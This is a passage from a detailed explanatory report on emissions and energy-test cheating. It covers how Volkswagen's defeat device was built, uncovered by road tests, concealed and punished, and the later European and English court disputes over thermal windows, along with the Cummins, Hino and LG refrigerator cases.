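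The software images were more reliable evidence, because many came from a website where Volkswagen offers official updates to repair shops. The Fiat image was weaker evidence because the researchers bought it from a tuning site, which described it as unmodified, but their findings broadly agreed with tests by Germany's vehicle authority. Volkswagen's guilty plea independently confirms the main points about its cars, including that the software recognized test cycles and checked the steering.

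### Who wrote the code

Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers had written any of the code they examined. Bosch built the control unit and wrote its software. A carmaker then adapted the unit to each model by setting values such as the temperature limits and the points on the curves. Bosch's code could compare a trip with a set of curves, but someone working for the carmaker had to enter curves that matched the American city cycle.

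Bosch cited this division of labor in its defense, telling Reuters in 2015 that each carmaker was responsible for how it calibrated Bosch's components and fitted them into a complete vehicle. But *Bosch implicated in VW cheating* (Cottrell, 2016) describes letters that German journalists found in evidence submitted to a US court. In March 2007 a Bosch employee reportedly advised Volkswagen to remove a description of the software's cheating functions from its official documentation. In June 2008 Bosch reportedly warned that Volkswagen's cars could lose their US certification if the software was developed further. If the reports are accurate, at least some people at Bosch understood what the software was for.

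A third company, IAV, an engineering firm half owned by Volkswagen, admitted in its own plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that it had helped to design the defeat device. In November 2006, an IAV employee prepared the documentation for a change to the acoustic function at Volkswagen's direction. IAV engineers also joined Volkswagen engineers on test drives in the United States to check whether the software worked. Volkswagen therefore did much more than fill in numbers, and the work was less neatly divided than one would infer from the code alone.

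Authorities disagreed about how much Bosch was to blame. DW's *Bosch pays 90-million-euro fine over diesel scandal* (2019) reports that prosecutors in Stuttgart fined it €90 million for negligence and said the initiative for the illegal software had come from carmakers' employees. But American states alleged that Bosch had programmed the software knowing how Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler would use it, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *AG Tong Announces Multistate Settlements with Fiat-Chrysler and Bosch over Defeat Devices* (2019). Bosch settled for $98.7 million without admitting the allegation. It said this was more than all its revenue from the control units in the affected cars.

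The trouble extended beyond Bosch to another supplier, Continental, which accepted a €100 million fine from German prosecutors for negligent supervision in connection with engine control units and their software (Continental, 2024).

The settlement with the states also changed what Bosch must do when a carmaker asks for new software. Under the Supreme Court of the State of New York's *Civil Consent Order and Judgment* (2019), Bosch may not develop a feature it knows is an illegal defeat device, and deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. It must examine requests for features that could make emissions controls work differently in official tests than on the road, and keep a record of its conclusions for five years. If it suspects a carmaker wants a defeat device, it must raise this with the carmaker, and at least two experienced employees must approve the feature before Bosch finishes work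 on it.

If Bosch then concludes that a carmaker has used its product as an illegal defeat device, it must tell EPA and California's regulator. Regulators may therefore get information from people who know the code, which no laboratory test can provide. But Bosch would be reporting its own customers, who can buy their next control units from another supplier.

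## How the Volkswagen cheating was found, hidden and punished

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by accident, while comparing American diesel emissions with European ones. European scientists had tested diesel cars on the road and found that they emitted, on average, four to seven times the NOx that EU standards allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted comparable figures for the United States. It expected American diesels to be cleaner because they had to meet tougher limits, according to Reuters' *VW's clean diesel strategy unraveled by outside emissions tests*.

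A team at West Virginia University took on the work. According to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the project began in November 2012, when representatives of the instrument maker Horiba contacted the university. The university proposed a study costing about $193,662 with all options included, and received about $69,387.

### Three diesels in California

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) identified its three cars only as A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (September 2015) confirmed that the two dirtiest were Volkswagens. They were a Jetta with a NOx trap and a Passat with urea injection. The third car, a BMW X5, also used urea.

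Each car carried a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust while the car drives. It measures the concentration of each pollutant and the flow of exhaust, which together give the grams emitted. Engineers can then divide the grams by the distance driven and compare the result with the legal limit, which was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile for these cars.

The team drove five routes. One followed the highway between Ontario, California, and downtown Los Angeles, and another went up from Ontario toward Mount Baldy and back down. The other three ran through the centers of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The team also drove the Passat to Seattle and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers. Separately, the two Volkswagens went through the official test cycle at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory in El Monte.

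| Car | NOx on the five routes | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | No test |

The laboratory visit was partly meant to check the portable equipment against better instruments. It also produced the most damaging evidence in the study, because the same two cars that ran clean in the laboratory had polluted heavily on the road.

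The team had already ruled out some ordinary explanations. None of the cars had stored a fault code, and all had been driven less than 15,000 miles, too little for much wear. The official cycle includes a cold start, which normally raises NOx, but the road tests began with warm engines, so their NOx results should have been lower.

A road test could expose the cheating because Volkswagen's software compared each trip with the speed patterns of official tests, and no drive through Los Angeles traffic matches those patterns for long. The testers only had to drive the car as its owner would, even if they didn't know the software existed.

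Road tests are much less repeatable than laboratory tests. On the trip to Seattle, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit but varied widely along the route. On some flat stretches, at a steady 120 kilometers per hour, the car met the limit, and a team that had driven only there might have concluded that it complied. But readings elsewhere were 15 or 35 times the limit, so high that even considerable imprecision hardly mattered.

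The results did not prove cheating. The BMW also exceeded the limit about tenfold on the mountain, and emissions controls can work poorly on a steep climb without any special software. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and confined their conclusions to the three cars. They suggested a technical reason for some of the Jetta's emissions, which rose further while the car was burning soot out of its filter. Someone with authority over Volkswagen had to take the matter further, and California's regulator did. The university's engine research center later wrote that the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and the California board "carried the torch" (CAFEE, 2019).

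### A year and a half of explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before the study came out. Their response is unusually well documented because Volkswagen had to agree to a statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. The statement identifies managers only by letter and position.

Engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions. Senior managers, including the head of engine development for the whole company, chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. On April 28, more than a year before Volkswagen admitted anything, the task force gave a product safety manager a presentation that included the fines the company might face for each car if regulators discovered the software.

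California's regulator, working with EPA, kept asking questions, which became more specific as it did more of its own testing. On October 1, 2014, Volkswagen employees told the regulator that driving patterns and technical problems explained why the cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. This was plausible because many diesels did emit more on the road, and a regulator who suspected an honest engineering failure would have expected a similar explanation.

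In December 2014, Volkswagen began a voluntary recall to deal with the high road emissions, according to EPA's later notice of violation. Employees told regulators and customers that new software would improve the cars. But the update Volkswagen distributed at about this time also contained the steering-wheel check, which made the defeat device better at recognizing a test.

The regulators then tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the repairs had only a limited benefit. None of the technical problems that Volkswagen had suggested could explain the readings. If California had accepted the recall and ended its investigation, the scheme might have lasted years longer.

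California made a similar inquiry into the company's larger engines. In January 2015 it said it would not approve the 2016 models with 3.0-liter diesels until Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that built the engine, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees said in a presentation on March 24 that the cars did not have it, although the engine had a defeat device of its own. California approved the cars the next day.

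Regulators finally succeeded by threatening to withhold certificates for the 2016 cars with 2.0-liter engines. Volkswagen could tolerate questions about cars it had already sold, but it could not sell the new ones without certificates. Senior managers asked for a briefing in July. In early August, two employees met a California official in Traverse City, Michigan, and still did not mention the software. On August 18, managers approved a script for continuing the concealment at the next meeting.

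At that meeting, on August 19, an employee ignored the script and told California's regulator that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer and on the road. On September 3, Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device to California and EPA. The manager who made the admission gave the false impression that he had only just found out. EPA publicly accused Volkswagen on September 18.

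Even then, the company admitted only what it had to. When EPA accused it over the 3.0-liter engines on November 2, Volkswagen said that no software had altered their emissions "in a forbidden manner". Audi acknowledged a defeat device to EPA 17 days later and admitted further illegal elements the following July.

### Deleted files

Between the August meeting and the formal admission, Volkswagen's American lawyers prepared a legal hold, an order to keep every document that might matter in a lawsuit. On August 26, they sent the text to an in-house lawyer at the company's headquarters in Wolfsburg, Germany.

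The lawyer met engineers the next day. He told them that a hold was coming soon and that they should check their documents. Several took this as advice to delete them. He repeated the suggestion on August 31, and the hold took effect at headquarters on September 1. At least two employees also asked contacts at an outside engineering firm to delete files. The head of engine development obtained a hard drive containing managers' emails from a colleague's office, and later asked his assistant to throw it away.

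About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. Volkswagen later recovered many of them forensically and reported the deletions to prosecutors. These steps are a large part of why the public record is so good, but investigators depended on the company to reconstruct evidence that its own staff had destroyed.

### The engineers who objected

Volkswagen managers knew about the scheme. In the fall of 2006, lower-level engineers, with their supervisors' support, raised objections with the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting that November, they explained to him what the software was for. According to the facts Volkswagen and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed on, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

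The team argued again in October 2007, at a meeting the statement calls contentious. The new head of the department let the project continue, knowing that the cars could pass only with the software. When engineers traced the broken parts to the defeat device in 2012, they used a document to explain it to two senior managers, who both told them to destroy the document. The following year, some employees were uneasy about adding the steering check and asked their superiors to decide. The superiors approved it.

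These objections all went to people who could have stopped the project but had a strong interest in continuing it. Bosch also reportedly sent warnings to Volkswagen, its customer. Nobody told a US regulator until August 2015, almost nine years after the engineers' first recorded protest.

The managers in the statement of facts ranked below Volkswagen's management board, though one of them supervised about 10,000 people. The guilty plea therefore did not settle how much the company's top executives had known, including the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn.

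### Locked software

While Volkswagen was still misleading California, the federal government was considering whether to let outsiders examine car software. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids people to break a digital lock that protects a copyrighted work, such as the code in an engine control unit. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant exemptions.

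The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for exemptions that would let owners repair and modify their vehicles' software and let researchers study its security and safety. Carmakers objected, and so did EPA in a July 2015 letter to the Copyright Office. The agency feared that owners would modify the software mostly to get more power or better fuel economy, and that many of these changes would increase emissions.

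EPA was worried about tampering by users, which is a real problem. But the same lock also protected circumvention by manufacturers, and two months later the agency accused Volkswagen of it. The foundation argued that independent researchers might have found the device sooner if the law had not discouraged them from looking.

The value of access to the code is easy to overstate. Contag and colleagues later found the device in Volkswagen's code, but by then they knew it existed and had leaked Bosch documents to guide them. Someone who opened the same file in 2012 would have seen an obscure function with "acoustic" in its name among thousands of others. The road test didn't require permission from a copyright office or knowledge of where to look. Once the test had raised suspicion, though, access to the code could have shortened the year and a half that regulators spent on false explanations.

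In October 2015 the Librarian of Congress granted exemptions for repair, lawful modification and good-faith security research, but delayed most of their effect on cars for a year. The exemptions did not excuse anyone from EPA's rules against tampering. They also did not require carmakers to hand over their code, so researchers still had to extract and interpret it without the carmaker's help.

### Estimating the deaths

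Researchers have to use models to estimate the harm from the cars' NOx, because nobody can trace a death to a particular Volkswagen. NOx helps form fine particles and ozone, which slightly raise the risk of death for a very large number of people.

In *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (2015), Barrett, Speth and colleagues estimated the number of deaths from the excess emissions of Volkswagen's cars in the United States. They used road measurements of how much the 2.0-liter cars exceeded the NOx limit, and estimated how far people had driven them from sales figures and a model of the car fleet. From these they calculated the total excess NOx, which they distributed over a map of the country in 50-kilometer squares. They then used an atmospheric model to estimate people's exposure to the resulting particles and ozone, and applied published relationships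 between exposure and death rates.

"Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health" estimated that excess emissions from 2008 to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10 to 150. Using the EPA's recommended value for a life, it put the social cost at about $450 million. It also estimated that bringing all the cars into compliance by the end of 2016 would prevent roughly 130 further early deaths.

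The estimated toll in Europe was much higher. *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles in Germany* (Chossière, Malina and colleagues, 2017) used a similar method to estimate that 2.6 million cars sold in Germany caused 1,200 early deaths across Europe, most of them outside Germany. That is nearly four times as many deaths per car as in the American study, which covered about 482,000 cars, partly because more people live downwind of European roads.

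The American interval is wide because every step of the estimate is uncertain, from how dirty the cars were to how dangerous the particles are. Readers can be fairly confident that the true American figure is neither zero nor in the thousands, but 59 is only a rough estimate.

### What Volkswagen paid

Volkswagen said in September 2015 that about 11 million of its diesels worldwide had the software. About 585,000 of them were in the United States, where the company paid by far the most per car.

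In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, namely conspiracy, obstruction of justice, and importing goods using false statements (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*). It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, a total of about $7,350 per car. General Motors' 1995 fine for its Cadillacs was about $23 per car.

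The $2.8 billion criminal fine could have been far larger. Applying the federal sentencing guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice took the financial loss caused by the offense and halved it to account for trial risk, which left $8.54 billion. It then multiplied that figure by between two and four, a multiplier raised in part by Volkswagen's size, the involvement of senior staff and the destruction of documents. This gave a range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. Volkswagen did not accept this analysis but agreed not to contest it. Prosecutors took about 20 percent off the low end because Volkswagen had cooperated once it was caught, then subtracted $11 billion for what it had already agreed to pay its customers and a fund to reduce NOx pollution, which left roughly the amount of the fine.

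The company also accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor with access to its records and staff. The Local reported that the $4.3 billion in penalties came on top of another $17.5 billion. This is consistent with *VW-Dieselskandal* (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026), which puts American fines and compensation at more than $20 billion. In 2020 Volkswagen put the worldwide cost of the scandal at €31.3 billion. The total has grown since, and trials continue.

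A study costing $69,387 led to all this. The size of Volkswagen's bill is weak evidence of how well penalties deter cheating, because a company deciding whether to cheat also considers its chances of being caught. In 2006 Volkswagen's managers had some reason to think those chances were small, because American regulators did not routinely test cars on the road. The company's last known defeat device had cost it $120,000.

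### The prosecutions

Two Volkswagen employees went to prison in the United States. James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the defeat device from the start, pleaded guilty and was sentenced in 2017 to 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan, got seven years. American prosecutors also charged Winterkorn, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

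German courts have moved slowly. The first large fraud trial opened in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters, in September 2021 and lasted almost four years. In May 2025 the court convicted four former managers. Two received prison sentences, of four and a half years and of two years and seven months, and two received suspended sentences. The convictions are under appeal.

Winterkorn resigned within days of EPA's accusation in 2015. His trial did not begin until September 2024. He denied any criminal responsibility in court, and after a few days of hearings the court interrupted the trial because he had had an accident. It has since provisionally discontinued the case because he is unfit to stand trial. As of November 2026, Pforzheimer-Zeitung reports, nobody knows whether the trial will resume.

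In return for payments, prosecutors dropped the cases against eight of the eleven people originally accused in the fourth trial. One of the eight was reportedly a former head of Volkswagen's American subsidiary, who paid €48,500.

The fifth and last large trial opened on November 24, 2026, with six defendants, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop the production and sale of more than nine million cars. Four trials are now running in Braunschweig, and the court has scheduled hearings in the last one until December 2028, more than 13 years after Volkswagen confessed.

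## Diesel vehicles after Volkswagen and the dispute over what counts as cheating

Volkswagen's software was designed to detect emissions tests. Much of the litigation since 2015 concerns diesel cars whose software doesn't try to detect a test but weakens the emissions controls in conditions that laboratory tests rarely include, such as cold weather. Carmakers say they had sound engineering reasons for this. Courts in the European Union and in England have applied the same legal definition of a defeat device to this software and reached very different conclusions.

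### How a thermal window works

Recirculating exhaust through the engine reduces NOx because the fuel burns with less oxygen and at a lower temperature. In cold weather, however, air diluted with exhaust may not get hot enough to ignite the fuel, and the engine can misfire. Soot and sticky deposits can also jam the recirculation valve. Very hot weather brings overheating and more soot. Engineers therefore reduce recirculation outside a certain temperature range, which lawyers call a thermal window.

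The best-known temperature window comes from *GSMB Invest*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2022. Cockerill (2026) gives its settings in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, the main English judgment on such software. Recirculation ran in full between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius and fell linearly below 15 degrees, reaching zero at −5.

At 5 degrees, halfway down that slope, the car recirculates half as much exhaust as it would in a warm laboratory. The official European test of the time, the New European Driving Cycle, took place at 20 to 30 degrees, so a car with this window would run its recirculation in full throughout the test. Driving on a cool morning takes the car outside the window, regardless of its speed pattern or steering.

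Two temperature windows with the same limits can behave differently because engineers can measure the temperature in different places. Air in the intake pipe is usually about 5 degrees warmer than the air outside once the car has been running for a while. A window that starts at 15 degrees in the intake therefore starts at roughly 10 degrees outdoors.

Both sides in the English case accepted that recirculation has to fall at some point, but they disagreed about at what temperature and how steeply. According to the claimants' summary, one Nissan began cutting recirculation when the intake air fell below 17 degrees, while one Peugeot-Citroën did so only below 5. A 2014 Mercedes E-Class began at an outdoor temperature of 15 degrees, which a later software update lowered to 0. The update suggests that the engine had not needed the cut to begin at 15, although Mercedes may have accepted more wear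 in return.

### The European court's reading

The EU's definition of a defeat device, in a 2007 regulation, follows the American one almost word for word. The dispute is over two of its phrases. To count as a defeat device, a device must sense conditions "for the purpose of" changing how the emissions controls work, and must make them less effective in "normal vehicle operation and use". The main exception is for devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to operate the vehicle safely.

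This definition can be read as covering any software that makes the controls less effective in normal driving, whatever the engineers intended, or as covering only software meant to run the controls differently in a test than on the road.

The EU Court of Justice has mostly judged devices by their effects. Its first ruling on defeat devices, *CLCV* in December 2020, dealt with software that recognized the approval test. The court held that a device which improves the emissions controls during the test is a defeat device even if the improvement sometimes occurs on the road too. It also held that carmakers could not justify such a device by saying it prevents gradual clogging and aging of the engine, because only sudden and exceptional damage counts.

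In July 2022 the court ruled on thermal windows in *GSMB Invest* and two other Austrian cases. The disputed software was the update Volkswagen had issued to remove its original cheat. The court held that normal conditions are those in which people in the EU actually drive, including temperatures below 15 degrees. A device that kept the car within the emissions limits only between 15 and 33 degrees and below 1,000 meters was therefore a defeat device.

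The carmaker could still rely on the engine-protection exception, but the court made it very narrow. The device must prevent an immediate risk of damage or accident to the engine that is serious enough to create a specific hazard while someone is driving. There must also have been no other technical solution when the authorities approved the car, and a carmaker can't reject an alternative just because it costs more or requires more frequent maintenance. The court also excluded any device that would have to operate for most of the year, reasoning that the exception would otherwise apply more often than the rule.

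A thermal window that starts at 15 degrees is very unlikely to pass that last test in much of northern Europe. In March 2023, the court added in *QB* that buyers of cars with illegal devices must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then set the compensation at between 5 and 15 percent of the purchase price, without requiring buyers to prove that the carmaker had deliberately deceived them.

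### Twenty cars in the High Court

The English case involves about 1.6 million owners of diesels built roughly between 2012 and 2018. The High Court in London tried the case using 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The claimants alleged about 40 defeat devices and said about seven detected the emissions test. They did not allege that any of the devices was the same as Volkswagen's.

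Lady Justice Cockerill rejected most of the claims in a judgment on July 10, 2026. She held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, or the boundary of the test conditions, and that its purpose must be to make the emissions controls work better under test than on the road. The High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), adds that it was not enough for the claimants to show that the controls worked less well outside the test.

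Brexit allowed her to disagree with the European court. The court's rulings from before the transition period ended, at the end of 2020, still carried weight as part of English law, but later ones did not bind her. *CLCV* was decided two weeks before that date, and the thermal window rulings came 18 months after it. So she followed *CLCV* in requiring that damage to the engine be sudden or exceptional, but departed from *GSMB Invest* on much of the rest.

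The claimants wanted the controls to work almost exactly the same on the road as in the test, at any temperature from −15 to 40 degrees. Cockerill wrote that, on their case, software that reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment or two at −10 degrees would be illegal. That standard would make nearly every diesel built in the period illegal, whoever the manufacturer.

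Some manufacturers argued that the law banned only true cheat devices. Others said that regulators should look at emissions as a whole, because reducing NOx can increase carbon dioxide, and that engineers needed wide discretion to balance the two. Cockerill thought some of these arguments came close to letting carmakers do whatever they liked as long as the car passed the test.

Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the emissions limits outside the test. If so, the ban on defeat devices was the main rule that could limit a car's emissions on the road, and a narrow definition of a defeat device leaves most of those emissions unregulated.

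The history of the definition gives some support to the narrow reading. The definition entered European law through an amendment that Bernd Lange, a member of the European Parliament, proposed in 1997. He later recalled worrying about manufacturers who could recognize the test cycle, and gave the American truck engines as an example. In a report from the same period, a parliamentary committee complained that the official test took place at an unrealistic room temperature, accepted that manufacturers "will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle", and called for a cold-weather test. The lawmakers seem to have seen poor performance in the cold as a fault in the test.

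But the words they borrowed came from an American rule that requires no intent to cheat, and the narrow reading makes some of those words almost redundant. Cockerill said this reading made it unnecessary to decide what normal driving conditions are, although the definition refers to them. It is also hard to imagine software that deliberately works better under test but needs to do so to protect the engine. The European court's reading has the opposite weakness. It covers so much ordinary engine software that the exceptions are needed to separate the acceptable from the unacceptable, and the court made the main exception almost impossible to use.

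Cockerill also said that, if she was wrong about purpose, normal driving would mean temperatures from 3 to 30 degrees and altitudes up to about 600 meters. That range is much narrower than the European court's, but it includes much of an English winter, so a temperature window that closes at 15 degrees would still be a problem for the manufacturer.

She would also have loosened the engine-protection exception. The European court allows it only when no other technical solution exists, which she wrote would oblige a carmaker to adopt an alternative even if it were "diamond-encrusted". She preferred to weigh how likely and how serious the danger was, and to consider cost, though it would almost never be decisive. She dismissed the most-of-the-year rule as judicial legislation, and asked why the law should allow less protection against a year-round danger to the engine than against one that arises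 "once in a blue moon". That is a good question where the danger is real, but the European court was concerned that carmakers would describe ordinary conditions as dangerous.

### The two devices that failed

Only two of the alleged devices met Cockerill's definition, and neither was a simple thermal window.

The Mercedes device kept the engine cooler by lowering its target temperature to 70 degrees. Normally, a wax thermostat lets coolant through to the radiator once the engine reaches 95 degrees. According to the claimants, the lower temperature reduced NOx and delayed other software from cutting exhaust gas recirculation.

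The device worked only when the outside air was between 15 and 35 degrees, the oil was below 81 degrees, and the engine was not working hard. It also had a timer, which ran for 1,300 to 1,600 seconds if the car started at between 20 and 30 degrees. The official test lasted 1,180 seconds. Mercedes called no company witnesses, and its engineering expert could not credibly explain the way the device worked. Cockerill inferred that the device's purpose was to recognize the test.

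Under her approach, a judge can infer a device's purpose from its settings, without a confession or an incriminating email. She was not persuaded that this device had made the emissions controls less effective. When engineers disabled it and reran the official test, NOx hardly changed. A reading based only on effects could therefore have allowed this device, even though it resembled Volkswagen's more than anything else in the case did.

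The second device, in some older Peugeot and Citroën cars, split the main injection of fuel into two. The device operated only when seven conditions were met at once, and those conditions coincided with the motorway section, the hardest part of the official test. Cockerill accepted that the device's main purpose was to reduce noise and soot. But it operated for only one second in the road tests, and she concluded that it was set up to give its best results in the official test.

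She rejected a similar claim about the NOx traps in Ford, Renault and Nissan cars. The claimants said engineers had timed the traps' cleaning so that the traps started the test empty and were cleaned again at the best moment during its fastest section.

### The difficulty of proving an effect

The English case suggests that a legal test based on effects is no easier to apply than one based on purpose, even though nobody has to work out what an engineer was thinking. In the spring of 2025 the parties restored the original software on the sample cars and drove them in laboratories and on the road. Results from identical tests on the same equipment typically varied by about 10 percent either way. The cars were old, there was little time to repeat tests, and some of the alleged devices never switched on. For a number of the devices, no test could show how much NOx that device alone had added.

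This sort of imprecision does not obscure a large gap between emissions in the laboratory and on the road, like the one West Virginia University found in Volkswagen's Jetta, but it may obscure the effect of a thermal window that adds a modest amount of NOx on a cool day. Cockerill required the claimants to prove the effect, and many of their allegations would have failed for that reason even under a broader definition.

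Carder, one of the researchers who had exposed Volkswagen, gave evidence for the claimants against Ford. When asked about better technology Ford might have used, he said he didn't think it was his job "to design a new Ford vehicle".

The choice of definition still mattered a great deal. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, a second judge, Constable (2026), records the claimants' calculation that 12 of the 20 cars would have had illegal devices under a broader definition. Under Cockerill's definition, three did, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën.

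### The appeal and the damages trial

Martyn Day, a lawyer for the claimants, said the ruling made Britain the only significant place in Europe where manufacturers could freely build and sell cars with such devices, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*. His claim is too strong for new cars, which now face tougher tests, but it fairly describes how the two legal systems treat older ones. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the carmakers argued their case was fundamentally different from Volkswagen's and that emissions controls may legitimately work differently in different conditions. The ruling also applies to about 800,000 similar claims against other manufacturers.

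On October 8, 2026, Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). They can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) says they intend to.

The claimants had also asked to postpone the damages trial due to start on October 26. Constable postponed it for the other manufacturers but not for Mercedes, which faces about 450,000 claimants, according to its barristers at Brick Court Chambers (2026). The claimants say their cars were worth less from the day they bought them. Mercedes has told a London court that it owes them nothing because they lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

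### Testing on the road

The EU changed the test for new cars while the courts were still hearing disputes about older models. The UK government's *Vehicle emissions testing programme* shows why the EU did so. Its engineers found a large gap between NOx emissions in the laboratory and on the road, and the gap remained even when they drove the official test pattern on an outdoor track. The speed pattern alone could not explain the difference, as one would expect if the emissions controls also responded to conditions such as temperature.

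Since September 2017 new types of car have had to pass a real-driving emissions test as well as a laboratory one. A tester attaches portable instruments to the car and drives it for 90 to 120 minutes in town, on country roads and on a motorway. The test's ordinary temperature range is 0 to 30 degrees, and its extended range is −7 to 35. A car that halves its exhaust gas recirculation at 5 degrees now risks failing.

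The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a tolerance called a conformity factor. For a diesel car, the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer. The first factor was 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams on the road. In 2020 it fell to 1.43 for new types, which allowed about 114 milligrams. It later fell to 1.1, which allowed 88.

Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, which justifies some tolerance, but a factor of 2.1 was far more than the inaccuracy required. It also gave carmakers time to redesign their engines. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors and won in 2018, but the EU Court of Justice overturned that decision in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue.

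Road tests and roadside sensors have since recorded much lower NOx from diesels approved under the new rules, and many of these cars emit less than the laboratory limit in ordinary driving. The test is only part of the reason, since urea injection was spreading anyway and the Volkswagen scandal had made dirty diesels embarrassing. Carmakers can still relax the controls in conditions the test doesn't cover, such as a hard frost. But the test now covers most driving in Europe, so the dispute over thermal windows matters much less for new cars.

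### Cummins and Hino

American authorities have had to argue less about purpose, because manufacturers must declare software that weakens emission controls, and regulators don't have to prove intent to cheat to enforce the ban on defeat devices. In December 2023 the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act. The government alleged that about 630,000 engines in Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices, and that about 330,000 later engines had auxiliary devices that Cummins had not disclosed. The penalty came to roughly $1,740 per engine, and a recall and other remedies took the total above $2 billion. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing and said it had seen no evidence that anyone acted in bad faith.

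Engineers at Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, altered emissions test data, ran tests improperly, and in some cases made up results for tests they had never run. Hino sold more than 105,000 of the affected engines in the United States between 2010 and 2022. It pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay more than $1.6 billion, about $15,000 per engine. It also accepted five years of probation, during which it may not import diesel engines it has made. A better test cycle would not have stopped Hino, because the regulator relied on the company to report the results.

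### American enforcement since 2025

The United States still bans defeat devices, but the federal government has relaxed enforcement, mostly in favor of owners and repair shops. In August 2025 EPA urged manufacturers to change software that sharply cuts a diesel truck's power when its urea runs out. The power loss is meant to make drivers refill the urea, but farmers and truckers complained that it left them stranded. In November President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had gone to prison for disabling emissions controls on trucks.

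In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' on-board diagnostic systems, though it could still bring civil cases. This change concerns tampering by users more than circumvention by manufacturers. The clearest change for carmakers came in July 2025, when Congress left the related fuel economy standards for cars in place but cut the civil penalty for missing them to zero.

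## Refrigerators and televisions that recognized energy tests

Household appliances must also go through standard laboratory tests, and some have used much less electricity in those tests than in people's homes. The harm is smaller than with diesel exhaust, and much of it falls on the buyer, who pays for the extra electricity.

### What an energy label is worth

A shopper can't tell how much electricity a refrigerator uses by looking at it. An energy label gives a grade or a yearly consumption figure, based on a test under fixed conditions. When the European Union introduced its television label in 2010, it hoped to steer buyers toward efficient models and give manufacturers a reason to build them. It expected the label and its minimum efficiency rules together to save up to 43 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2020.

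The label also rewards a manufacturer that improves only the test result. A better grade helps sell the appliance, and the manufacturer never pays the running costs. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2021* (2019), which covers televisions and other displays, manufacturers assess their own products before sale, a form of self-attestation (a maker's signed statement that its product complies). National authorities may test the product later, but they normally use the same published method, so an appliance that performs well only under that method will pass both times.

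### LG's storage mode

In 2007 and 2009 LG applied to register several refrigerators in Australia, and it marketed them as using 738 kilowatt-hours a year. The refrigerators had a "storage mode", which switched on when nobody had opened the door for a sustained period, according to CyberShack's *LG To Compensate Consumers*. *LG fridges*, by the Australian consumer group Choice, adds that the conditions of the energy test also triggered the mode. The label therefore showed how much energy the refrigerators used when nobody was opening them.

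Avenell reported in the trade press that Choice measured consumption of 876 kilowatt-hours a year, 19 percent more than advertised. Algar reported in the same publication that the regulator put the excess in regular mode at 10 percent.

Storage mode saved electricity while a household was on vacation, but it also let the freezer's temperature swing widely, which Choice said could harm the food. Dynamic Business reported that Choice believed the refrigerators contained a device banned since 2007, and that LG's marketing director in Australia said the company had not deliberately broken the law.

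LG had been in trouble over labels before. Choice lists washing machines that LG advertised with a water rating in 2004 before they were certified, and five air conditioners with overstated efficiency in 2006. In the United States, LG had also settled a dispute over the reported energy use of some refrigerators, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Reaches Agreement with LG Electronics, USA, On Refrigerator Energy Matter* (2008). These cases could reflect carelessness about as easily as dishonesty.

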